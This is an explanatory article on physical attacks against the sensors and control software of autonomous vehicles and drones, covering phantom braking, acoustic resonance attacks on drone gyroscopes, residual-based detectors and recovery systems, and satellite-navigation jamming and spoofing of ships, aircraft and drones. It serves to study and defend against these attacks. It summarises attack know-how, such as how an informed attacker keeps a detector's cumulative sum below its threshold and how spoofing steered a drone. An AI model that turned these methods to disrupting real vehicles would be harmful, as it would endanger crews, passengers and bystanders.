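# Attacks on the sensors and AI of autonomous systems as a reliability problem

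## Dependability, and where attacks fit in it

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or delivery robot, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each step. Engineers judge such machines by their dependability, which is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Worn parts, design mistakes and bad weather threaten dependability, and so do people who deliberately try to make the machine fail. Dependability engineering has formally recognized attackers as a threat since 1992, but its methods for estimating how often a system will fail were developed for accidental faults.

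### A car that brakes for nothing

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla cars that slowed sharply on the highway with nothing in front of them, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports 1,182 complaints to the regulator about a population of 695,000 cars. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds while its driver-assistance system was on, often in sunshine on a road with shadows across it. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator and kept going, and the investigators identified no collisions. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026 without naming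 a cause, and said that closing it did not mean it had found there was no defect.

The file contains no evidence of an attacker. But the event by itself, a car braking for an obstacle that is not there, has at least three possible causes.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-facing sensors, lists contamination, such as dirt or water, among the outside influences that weaken a sensor's signal or generate false detections. Mud on the window of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) mostly blinds it. Spray thrown up by another vehicle can produce false detections. In the road tests for *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), the droplets left a strip of clutter in the lidar readings, and the detection software reported objects inside it, more often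 at higher speeds.

A design flaw can also make a vehicle misjudge where an obstacle is. In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar was recalling more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software failed to save a setting. According to *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, in the trade magazine Land Line, the software falls back on a default that places the radar farther to the left than it really is, so a slow vehicle in the next lane registers as one straight ahead.

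Someone can also send the sensor a false signal. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of nearly two decades of research on machines that couple computing to physical motion, describes lidar spoofing that adds false obstacles to the sensor's data and can also remove real ones from it.

A passenger could not tell these causes apart, and investigators may need a long time to do so. Eleven drivers in France have filed a legal complaint over cars that stopped without warning. When *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reported on the case in July, the transport ministry was looking into both software and sensor faults.

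### Reliability, safety and security

The vocabulary for sorting such cases comes largely from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It treats dependability as covering five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service, which engineers often express as the probability of running for a given time or distance without failure. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity means that nothing has improperly altered the system, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. The paper also defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This second definition is more useful in practice, because every real system fails sometimes and somebody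 has to decide how much failure is acceptable. NHTSA made such a judgement when it cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

A system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, 2019). For example, a robotaxi that never leaves its depot is safe but provides no service. The Teslas delivered incorrect service for a few seconds at a time, which is a lapse of reliability, but on NHTSA's evidence they remained safe. One reason is that a driver had a foot near the accelerator, a safeguard that a driverless car lacks. The attributes can also conflict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the same vocabulary to AI agents working through long tasks, gives the example of stopping, which can preserve safety but prevents the agent from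 completing its task.

Avižienis and colleagues define security as a combination of availability, integrity and confidentiality. Confidentiality, which is not one of the original five attributes, is the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information. In a secure system, availability means availability for authorized actions only, and integrity means the absence of unauthorized alterations. Drowning out a car's satellite-navigation signal attacks availability, while substituting a false signal that the receiver accepts attacks integrity. Copying the car's trip records breaches confidentiality but does not affect the driving, so confidentiality matters least to whether the machine will keep working. Security therefore overlaps with reliability, but neither guarantees the other, and an insecure car may run well for years because nobody has attacked it.

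### From fault to failure

In the 2004 scheme, a failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. This wording is accurate because identifying the fault takes a judgement that investigators sometimes cannot make. Many errors never cause a failure. A redundant part may mask the error, the system may overwrite it, or the service may never use the corrupted state. A fault can also lie dormant until some input activates it.

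*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software-engineering standard in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation. The 2004 order of fault, error, then failure suits physical attacks better because it starts from the cause.

An external fault needs a vulnerability to do damage. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. They call a prior vulnerability necessary in one passage and only usual in another, and the weaker claim is probably safer. A vulnerability need not be a mistake, because designers may deliberately leave out a protection to save money or make the product easier to use. In these terms, the three routes to phantom braking are as follows.

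| | Road spray | Lost radar setting | False laser echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Droplets in the path of the lidar | Software that does not save a setting | Pulses that imitate reflections |
| Class | External, no malice | Internal, from development, no malice | External, malicious |
| Weakness inside the system | Detector that takes clutter for objects | The fault itself | Receiver that cannot tell whose pulse has arrived |
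| Error | Obstacle in the list of detected objects | Vehicle in the next lane placed straight ahead | Obstacle in the list of detected objects |

Spray and an attacker's false echoes lead to the same error, and a detector that could reject an implausible cluster of points might help against both. But an attack leaves the defender with less choice about where to intervene. Unlike an office network, which can keep strangers out, a car on a public road has to let in light and radio waves from anyone nearby, so the defender mostly has to address weaknesses inside the system.

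Malicious faults entered this scheme late. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on common terms in 1980, and its first synthesis appeared in 1985. The 1992 book *Dependability: Basic Concepts and Terminology* then added security as an attribute and intentional malicious faults as a class. Later work split security into its three components, and the 2004 paper extended the treatment of malicious faults by dividing them into two groups. Malicious logic is harmful code, such as a trapdoor planted during development or a virus that arrives in use. Intrusion attempts come from outside during operation, and the paper expressly includes physical means such as radiation, heating and power fluctuations. It also notes that an intrusion resembles a natural disturbance that gets in through poor shielding. Sound aimed at a drone or light aimed at a lidar fits the paper's definition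 of an intrusion attempt.

### How an error travels through the machine

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the traditional self-driving system as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, lidar, radar and navigation receivers produce raw readings. Perception identifies objects in the readings, such as a pedestrian or a parked van, while localization estimates the vehicle's position. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Prediction estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

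The fault-error-failure sequence repeats along this chain, because the failure of one component is an external fault for the component that depends on it. Suppose the lidar output contains a cluster of false points thirty metres ahead. The lidar has failed, in the technical sense, and perception receives wrong input. Perception labels the cluster as a stationary vehicle. Fusion may discard this object if the camera shows an empty road. If fusion keeps it, prediction forecasts that it will stay still, planning selects a lower speed and control applies the brakes. The last three modules have worked to specification. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors across modules among the drawbacks of the modular design.

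The chain is also a loop, since braking changes the car's position and speed, and therefore the next set of readings. In Bulusu's model, a controller computes its command from a reference, such as the desired path, and an estimate of the vehicle's state, with no access to the state itself. An attacker who can bias the measurements can therefore influence the commands without tampering with the software, and a small bias can grow with each pass through the loop.

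Newer designs merge several of these jobs. An end-to-end system learns to map sensor input to a trajectory, and vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce actions, add language-based reasoning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* presents the change as a remedy for poor interfaces, since a perception module may do well on a detection score that has little to do with good driving. But merging also makes faults harder to analyze. In a modular system, the ghost obstacle is an entry in a list, and an engineer can write a check that compares it with another sensor's data, but a single network may contain no such entry. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* similarly argues that end-to-end models without a language component offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning.

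### Four means of getting dependability

Avižienis and colleagues sort the countermeasures into four groups. One group, fault prevention, keeps faults from arising. For an autonomous vehicle, this starts with the chips, which Jenihhin and colleagues say should come from a manufacturing process with a low and well-understood defect rate.

Fault tolerance means avoiding failure even when faults occur, usually by detecting an error and recovering from it. For example, *SoilingNet* (2019) describes a system that recognizes a dirty camera lens and triggers a spray of warm water. The detector must raise few false alarms because unnecessary sprays would empty the water tank.

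Fault removal covers debugging before release and repair afterwards. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because conservatively tuned camera software could make the collision-avoidance system brake earlier than drivers expected. The remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) is a software update at the dealer. The cars were braking too soon for something real, which is a milder fault than braking for nothing. Even so, in four of the 376 reports Hyundai had received, the car was hit from behind by another vehicle.

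Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what effects they will have. One method is to cause faults deliberately, as in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which evaluates safety by corrupting the information that passes from perception to motion planning. Another method is to drive and count failures, though Jenihhin and colleagues cite a calculation that this would take billions of miles.

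Fault prevention and tolerance enable a system to deliver good service, while fault removal and forecasting provide the grounds needed to justify trusting it. Attacks complicate removal and forecasting more than prevention and tolerance. For example, a defence may work against a spoofed signal even though nobody can estimate how often it will be needed.

### What an attacker changes

Reliability researchers long left attacks to others. The 2019 survey by Jenihhin and colleagues covers chips, processor designs and safety standards, but refers readers to a separate study for security. Its final comment gives one reason the two fields are hard to merge: testers want to observe a system's internal state, while security often requires hiding it. The division persists in a 2026 paper by Possenti and colleagues, which sorts sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined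 ones, with no category for attacks. The paper does list crosstalk, in which one lidar picks up pulses from another. A spoofed echo is physically very similar, but someone produces it deliberately. Bulusu's scheme accounts for this difference by recording the origin of each disturbance, adversarial or not, separately from the layer where it appears and the effect it has.

An attacker makes a difference because they can choose which fault to activate. Most design faults that survive into a large, complex system are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that only a rare combination of internal state and input activates them. In ordinary traffic that rarity protects the system, and a combination that occurs once in ten billion miles barely changes a reliability figure. But it gives no protection against someone who has found the combination and can supply it at will. In the paper's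 terms, the elusive fault has then become a solid one, because someone can reproduce its activation.

Timing matters as much. NHTSA closed the Tesla case partly because the braking did not reduce the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision, which depended on the traffic as well as the cars. Sudden braking is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind, as in the four Hyundai crashes, and an attacker who can see the road can wait until one is.

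An attack that works once will probably work again, on the same car and on every other car with the same software. This undermines a standard assumption of fault tolerance, that redundant parts fail independently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows the benefit of independence with a design that places a verified safety layer beside a learned obstacle detector. A fault in the detector reaches the rest of the system only if the safety layer is also faulty, and the analysis treats that layer as fault-free within its verified domain. This is a strong guarantee for the faults it covers, but if two layers of any such design read the same sensor, a false signal at that sensor reaches both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it invalidates any calculation that multiplies the failure probabilities of separate channels.

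Attackers also adapt, unlike mud and spray. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Such a decline is decent evidence that a problem caused by a design flaw or misleading light is passing, but if attacks were the cause, it would show only that the old method was no longer in use. Adaptation also makes attacks harder to detect. The 2004 paper notes that intrusion detection usually relies on likelihood checks, which flag improbable events, and Bulusu describes attackers who shape their disturbances to match the noise that the system expects.

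Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged that evaluating security against intentional faults was widely considered unfeasible, because it had no accepted basis in probability theory. Without one, anyone who claims a system is dependable has to specify which attacks the claim covers. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) reached a similar position on certification in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series on trust in autonomous systems. They wrote that an argument that a system is safe holds only for the environment and the fault and threat models it assumes, and that autonomous systems may have to work in environments that include adversaries.

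## Sound waves that upset drone gyroscopes, and recovery in flight

A small drone needs far fewer steps to keep its balance than a self-driving car needs to steer. A gyroscope measures how fast the drone is rotating, and a flight controller changes the rotor speeds to cancel any rotation the pilot or autopilot did not command. In 2015 a South Korean team showed that sound alone could disrupt this process. Later researchers have traced the resulting error almost reading by reading and tested ways to keep the drone in the air despite it.

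### How sound becomes a false rotation

The gyroscope is a microelectromechanical system (MEMS), a device with moving parts small enough to fit on a chip. A mass on springs vibrates continuously along one axis. When the chip rotates, the Coriolis effect makes the mass move sideways as well, just as a ball rolling across a turning merry-go-round seems to curve to someone riding on it. This sideways movement is proportional to the speed of rotation, and the chip measures it electrically.

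Like anything on a spring, the mass has a resonant frequency, at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement. Sound waves supply such pushes, so a tone at that frequency can shake the mass sideways while the chip sits still, and the electronics then register a rotation that is not happening. Manufacturers usually place the resonance above the range of human hearing, where everyday noise is unlikely to excite it, and some keep the frequency confidential. Neither measure removes the vulnerability, which is inherent in this type of gyroscope because it needs a mass that can move.

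### Twenty crashes in twenty trials

Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, played single tones at 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers and looked for abnormal output. Seven models resonated, and the spread of their readings grew by a factor of up to 31 even though the chips were fixed in place. The other eight may not be immune, because the data sheets for five of them list a resonance that the test did not find.

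The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small speaker 10 centimetres above each one's gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other was unaffected. Its gyroscope resonated only on the vertical axis, the axis used to measure changes of heading. It also had a magnetometer, an electronic compass that senses heading by different physics.

The drone that crashed used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the most common method in open-source flight software. A PID controller adds up three corrections. The first is proportional to the current gap between the desired and measured rotation, the second to the gaps accumulated so far, and the third to how quickly the measurement is changing. The accumulated term had almost no weight in this drone, but the false readings were large and changed fast, so they inflated the other two.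 The corrections outweighed the pilot's throttle command, and the rotor commands swung between their permitted minimum and maximum. The drone dropped at once while the pilot was still commanding it to climb. The software did not check or filter the gyroscope's output. When the team replayed the recorded data in simulation, a fluctuation 37% as large was enough to drive the rotor commands across their whole range.

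In the flight whose logs the team published, the drone climbed normally again once the sound stopped. The fault was temporary and did not damage the sensor, so someone who examined a wreck afterwards would probably find a working gyroscope and no sign of an attack.

Twenty crashes in 20 trials put the chance of a crash above about 86%, with 95% confidence, for that drone with a speaker attached to it. They are much weaker evidence about a speaker on the ground. Son and colleagues calculated that their speaker would have lost its effect beyond about 17 centimetres, and that a commercial long-range loudspeaker might work from about 38 metres, but they tested neither distance in flight. The longest demonstrated range for a sound attack on motion sensors and similar devices is 7.7 metres, according to Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor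 Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks that use signals a sensor was never meant to measure. They add that the attacker must know the particular sensor's resonant frequency and typically needs an amplifier that is awkward to carry. On this evidence, a delivery drone in open air is a difficult target, though it would be easier to attack while hovering close to the ground.

### Why irregular timing brings the drone down

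Drones also carry accelerometers, which measure changes in speed and, like gyroscopes, contain a mass on a spring. In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues extended the attack to these sensors in *WALNUT*. They described the false signal as a simple wave added to the true one, and showed that an attacker could choose the frequency of the false output. An attacker could therefore falsify the sensor's readings as well as make it unusable, and might be able to steer the drone. They suggested defences including a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations and keeps slow ones, and reading the sensor at random times that an attacker cannot predict.

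In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) found problems with both defences after noticing a discrepancy in their experiments. They added resonating sensors to a flight simulator. The drone usually kept hovering when the whole simulation ran in software, but it crashed every time when the same flight software ran on a real control board connected to the simulator.

The board read its sensors 250 times a second. The mass vibrates thousands of times a second, too fast for the board to follow, so the readings trace out a slower wave that does not exist. For example, a vibration of 5,100 cycles a second appears as one of 100 cycles. This effect, called aliasing, also makes the spokes of a spinning wheel seem to turn slowly on film. The drone's filter removed everything above 30 cycles a second, and its controls responded only to changes slower than about 5 cycles a second. Most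 false waves would therefore have disappeared before doing harm if the readings had been perfectly regular.

Real boards take readings at irregular intervals. The operating system guarantees that each task will finish by a deadline but not that it will run at an exact moment, and the sensor's clock is not synchronized with the board's. This irregularity, called sampling jitter, spreads the false wave across many frequencies, including the low ones that the filter lets through. In simulation, jitter above 80 microseconds was enough to crash a drone whose gyroscope was resonating, and 6 microseconds was enough for an accelerometer. The team measured about 103 microseconds on a commercial drone. They then fed false signals into the software of a real drone in flight. It crashed with its natural timing but stayed up when they generated the signals as if the timing were exact.

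Sampling jitter is a dormant fault. It makes the filter ineffective, but it meets the board's timing requirements and makes no noticeable difference in normal flight, so ordinary testing gives no reason to fix it. Random sampling is worse because it adds irregularity on purpose. It makes the sensor harder to spoof, but Jeong and colleagues found that it also made the drone easier to crash, so it trades availability for integrity.

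The same smearing limits an attacker's control over a drone in flight. To steer it, the attacker would have to keep the false signal within a band only 5 cycles wide, while jitter spreads the signal and temperature changes shift the gyroscope's resonant frequency. Jeong and colleagues consider this extremely difficult. An attacker could therefore more plausibly use sound to bring a drone down than to take control of it.

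### Detecting a false reading

Shielding a gyroscope from sound can help prevent the fault. When Son and colleagues placed various materials between the speaker and a gyroscope, the effect fell to between 16% and 60% of its original size, depending on the axis. But enclosing the sensor can trap heat and interfere with other components. Because some sound may still reach the gyroscope, the drone also has to detect the fault and tolerate it.

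Most detectors for this purpose rely on a property that a machine must have because it obeys the laws of physics. *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) calls such a property a physical invariant. For example, if a car is rolling down a hill, a satellite receiver that reports no movement must be wrong. A drone's detector makes this kind of check many times a second.

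It first predicts the next reading from the drone's present state and the commands it has just sent to the rotors. The prediction comes from a model, which engineers either train on data from normal flights or build from known equations of motion, using flight data to fill in quantities such as the drone's inertia. The detector then compares the prediction with the actual reading. The size of the difference is the residual. A single large residual may be only a gust of wind, so the detector keeps a running total. In a common method, the cumulative sum, it subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and adds the rest:

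new total = old total + residual − allowance

The total never goes below zero. If it exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose a gyroscope's residual is normally about 1 degree per second and the allowance is 2. In calm air the total stays at zero. The table shows invented figures for a three-reading gust, a crude attack, and an attack by someone who knows the settings.

| Reading | Gust: residual | Gust: total | Crude attack: residual | Crude attack: total | Informed attack: residual | Informed attack: total |
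|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 25 | 2 | 20 |

With a threshold of 10, the detector catches the crude attack at the third reading but also raises a false alarm over the gust. With a threshold of 20, it raises no alarm over the gust but catches the attack two readings later. At 250 readings a second, this means the controller acts on false data for another 8 milliseconds.

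The informed attacker never triggers the higher threshold. They use up the whole margin in four readings and then hold the residual at 2 degrees per second, which the allowance cancels exactly. The controller adds up rotation over time to work out the drone's angle, so after ten seconds its estimate is wrong by 20 degrees unless another sensor corrects it. A smaller allowance would limit the attacker to a smaller steady error, but it would also cause false alarms unless the model's predictions improved.

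Akowuah and Kong note that engineers have monitored machines in this way for decades to catch equipment failures and random faults, which, unlike an attacker, cannot adapt to the detector's settings. For sound, though, the informed attack is probably the lesser worry, because it requires fine control over the false reading, which Jeong and colleagues found hard to achieve in flight. Satellite signals give an attacker more control over the false reading.

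### Flying on after the alarm

Many detectors respond to an alarm with a fail-safe action, such as a forced landing. This may save the drone, but the delivery fails, which could be all the attacker wanted. The landing may also fail if the gyroscope is under attack, because a drone needs to know its own rotation to land under control. Researchers have therefore looked for a substitute for the corrupted sensor.

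An early defense was to replace the attacked sensor with software. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles*, built a model of the vehicle that predicts what each sensor should be reading. When a physical sensor comes under attack, the controller switches to the prediction. Errors then build up because the model has no fresh measurements of the quantity it is predicting. Jeong and colleagues say this kind of recovery is useful for a few seconds and needs other sensors that the attack has not reached.

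Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *PID-Piper* that the controller was part of the problem. PID control is designed to compensate for brief, random errors, like those from wind, and it overreacts when an attacker keeps introducing errors. In one of their flights, false satellite signals produced a position error of no more than 0.2 metres, yet the drone's sideways tilt swung between 10 degrees one way and 20 degrees the other. Giving the same controller better estimates reduces this overreaction but does not eliminate it.

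PID-Piper therefore adds a second controller, a neural network that predicts the command the PID controller would give if there were no attack. The network doesn't use the inputs that magnify small errors most, such as raw acceleration readings. In an early comparison under attack, the PID controller's tilt commands were off by 8.1 degrees on average, and the network's by 0.9 degrees. PID-Piper keeps a cumulative sum of the difference between the two controllers' commands. When the sum crosses the threshold, the network takes over, and it hands control back when the difference shrinks.

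The evaluation covered three real vehicles and three simulated ones. A mission counted as complete if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination. Under attack, PID-Piper completed 83% of missions, against 13% for the method of Choi and colleagues, which the team had to reconstruct because its code was not public. No vehicle crashed or stalled under PID-Piper, so the remaining 17% finished more than 10 metres from their destination. Against attacks designed to stay below the threshold, PID-Piper limited the deviation to about a seventh of that under the next best method.

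These are good results for the attacks in the test, but the team simulated those attacks by altering sensor values in software, without using sound, and the real vehicles covered only about 50 metres. PID-Piper also raised no false alarms, but the data set contained only 30 attack-free missions for each vehicle, which is too few to rule out a rate of one false alarm per hundred flights. An operator with thousands of flights a day would need to know whether the rate is that high. The 83% figure is the chance of completing a mission if an attack occurs, so calculating overall reliability also requires an estimate of how often attacks occur.

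The design also assumes that the software is intact, that nobody has tampered with the training data, and that the attacker does not target every sensor at once. Pattabiraman (2022), a member of the team, acknowledged in a presentation that PID-Piper could not handle simultaneous attacks on just two sensors, the gyroscope and the satellite receiver. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's next system, DeLorean, which adds a diagnosis step that uses a factor graph, a map of how the different quantities depend on one another, to work out which sensors are under attack. DeLorean then replaces their readings with states recorded earlier in the flight, and returns to the real sensors when the attack subsides. The recorded states must be sound for this to work, and an attack that began slowly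 and went unnoticed could contaminate them before the diagnosis started.

Jeong and colleagues instead tried to clean up the corrupted signal itself, which would work even if every motion sensor were resonating. Their system, UnRocker, uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. They trained and tested it on about 32 million pairs of clean and corrupted readings from simulated flights. To test it against real sound, they attached a speaker to a drone that carried two motion-sensor chips with different resonant frequencies. The drone used the chip unaffected by the sound to fly, and that chip's readings also served as the reference. UnRocker cut the typical error in the other chip's gyroscope from 0.71 to 0.044 radians per second (about 41 to 2.5 degrees per second).

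That was a correction of recorded data, however, and a drone needs the corrected reading immediately. In simulated flights with a real control board, drones that used corrected accelerometer readings reached all their waypoints, but those that used corrected gyroscope readings crashed after a short time. The drone could tolerate a delay of 2.8 seconds in its accelerometer data but only 24 milliseconds in its gyroscope data, and sending the readings to a separate computer and back took 30 milliseconds. The same instability appeared when the researchers delayed accurate gyroscope readings by 30 milliseconds without any attack, so the delay added by the defence was enough to cause it. The team suggests that a processor on board the drone might remove most of the delay, but their experiments did not include one.

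A simpler form of fault tolerance is to fit a second sensor that resonates at a different frequency. Xiao and colleagues say that attacking several sensors at once is difficult because different types of motion sensor usually have different resonances. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* that a false motion reading does damage only if it dominates the combined estimate from all the sensors. However, they add that drones depend heavily on motion sensors because a drone has to correct its balance up to 400 times a second. Even accurate readings from a slower sensor may therefore arrive too late to help.

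The second sensor also has to resonate at a different frequency from the first. The two chips on the drone in the UnRocker experiment had gyroscopes with different resonances, but their accelerometers resonated at similar frequencies, so the sound disturbed both accelerometers at once. The researchers had to abandon that part of the test because they had no undisturbed accelerometer to use as a reference. This was a common-cause failure, and the second accelerometer provided no redundancy against the attack. Xiao and colleagues propose building several masses with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that at least one mass keeps working during an attack. This would avoid redesigning the circuit board and flight software for another chip.

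## False satellite signals in aircraft, ships and drones

Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure a vehicle's motion but not its position. Most drones, ships and airliners get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS) or its European, Chinese and Russian equivalents. Armed forces now broadcast interfering signals around several war zones, mainly to stop drones and missiles, and civilian ships and aircraft receive them too. Field data on this attack therefore come from thousands of ships and flights, whereas the evidence on sound attacks comes almost entirely from laboratories.

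### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, the time, and data about its own orbit. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it until the two line up, which shows how long the signal took to arrive. Multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. An error of a millionth of a second changes the distance by 300 metres, and the clock in an ordinary receiver is much worse than that. Every distance therefore contains the same unknown error:

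measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver's clock error

The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates. These and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from four satellites. Solving the equations also gives it the exact time, which many systems use for purposes other than navigation.

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak. Hunt, in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, notes that even a modest transmitter can overpower them, and that until recently only military signals had security features. *GPS Interference*, a 2024 briefing by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, says that most devices "blindly trust the signals that are received".

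Jamming covers the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate a position and normally reports the loss. Spoofing supplies imitation signals, from which the receiver calculates a wrong position and reports it as valid. A speaker quoted by the NBAA (2024), a US business-aviation association, considered spoofing a far greater concern because most business aircraft can switch to other equipment when they lose GPS, but nothing prompts the switch if the data still look valid. Jamming can also aid spoofing, because a receiver that has lost the real satellites will search for new signals and may find the false ones.

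Aviation receivers check their own results. With more than four satellites in view, a receiver can leave out each one in turn and recalculate its position. If one position fits its signals much better than the rest, the omitted satellite was probably faulty. The method assumes that few signals are wrong at once. OPSGROUP, an association of flight-operations staff, prepared its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) with the help of 950 pilots, engineers and officials. The report points out that the method cannot detect spoofing when all the signals are false, because false signals from one source agree with each other. The safeguard was built for independent faults, so it is vulnerable to this common-cause failure.

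The equations also explain why, when one antenna sends all the false signals, all receivers in range compute roughly the same false position, wherever they are. The signals reach any given receiver with the same extra delay, which the receiver treats as an error in its own clock. In August 2024 most spoofed aircraft around Cyprus appeared to be at Beirut airport, and later that month at Amman.

### The 2012 drone test

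In December 2011 Iran captured a US surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said that false GPS coordinates had brought it down. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the Iranian claims highly questionable, but their group at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether the method would work on a civilian drone. They ran the test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security.

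The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a drone about 1.5 metres long and similar to those police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, holding its position automatically. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the researchers broadcast signals that closely matched the genuine ones but were stronger, and the drone's receiver followed them without interruption. The researchers then shifted the false position, and the autopilot tried to correct for the movement by flying the drone in the opposite direction.

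The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS supplied, but its height estimate still depended on GPS. Its software used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. When the false signals indicated a climb, the drone descended, and the team forced it sharply downwards in the last three demonstrations.

The tests demonstrated short-term control in all three dimensions, with a safety pilot ready to stop the drone from drifting away. Because the false signals had broken the autopilot's feedback loop, an attacker who wanted to steer the drone would need to know its true position to within metres, in real time, as well as how its autopilot would react and where it was programmed to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that causing a crash is not difficult but that fine control is. The same is true of sound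 attacks on gyroscopes. The group later published a journal article, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014). A decade after the test, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* found popular DJI and Autel drones still vulnerable in a test chamber, though taking over a drone completely again required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

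The number of people who could do this is uncertain. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a comparable device from scratch with a year's work. They also warned that a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to disrupt a drone's navigation, though not to take it over seamlessly.

### Counting the ships and flights

On 28 February 2026, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, tracking maps wrongly showed ships in nearby waters as being at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. Windward, a shipping-intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships that day, Hunt reported. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours. Lloyd's counted fewer ships over more days, so the two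 firms evidently used different criteria. Lloyd's daily count of events rose from 350 to 672 by 2 March, and Windward's count of places where jamming disrupted ships' tracking signals rose from 21 to 38 in a day. In November, Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* described the maritime jamming of early 2026 as the most concentrated on record.

OPSGROUP estimated that about 300 flights a day were spoofed in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. Its data came from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services, a company founded by the researcher Benoit Figuet. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports that Figuet gave a figure of around 900 flights a day in April 2026, but this was for GPS interference in general. The lower figure may reflect a change in the fighting or in what was counted, so it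 is not evidence that receivers have improved.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has a longer series based on data recorded by aircraft. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) shows that GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures count losses of signal, so they probably miss many cases in which a receiver kept producing a false position.

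An average like this poorly predicts the risk on any particular route. In one month of 2024, spoofing affected at least 5,655 flights in the air-traffic region around Cyprus, while much of the world had none. Worn parts fail on different aircraft at different times, but a spoofing transmitter affects every receiver in range at once. All of those aircraft then need controllers and ground beacons at the same time.

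Nearly all of these crews are bystanders. OPSGROUP found no example of a direct attack on a civilian aircraft, and IATA names armed forces as the largest source of deliberate interference. Tests can also disrupt GPS far from any war. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages, and the track of one container ship briefly showed a speed above 100 knots. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) say the most likely source was a scheduled GPS test at the Point Mugu Sea Range.

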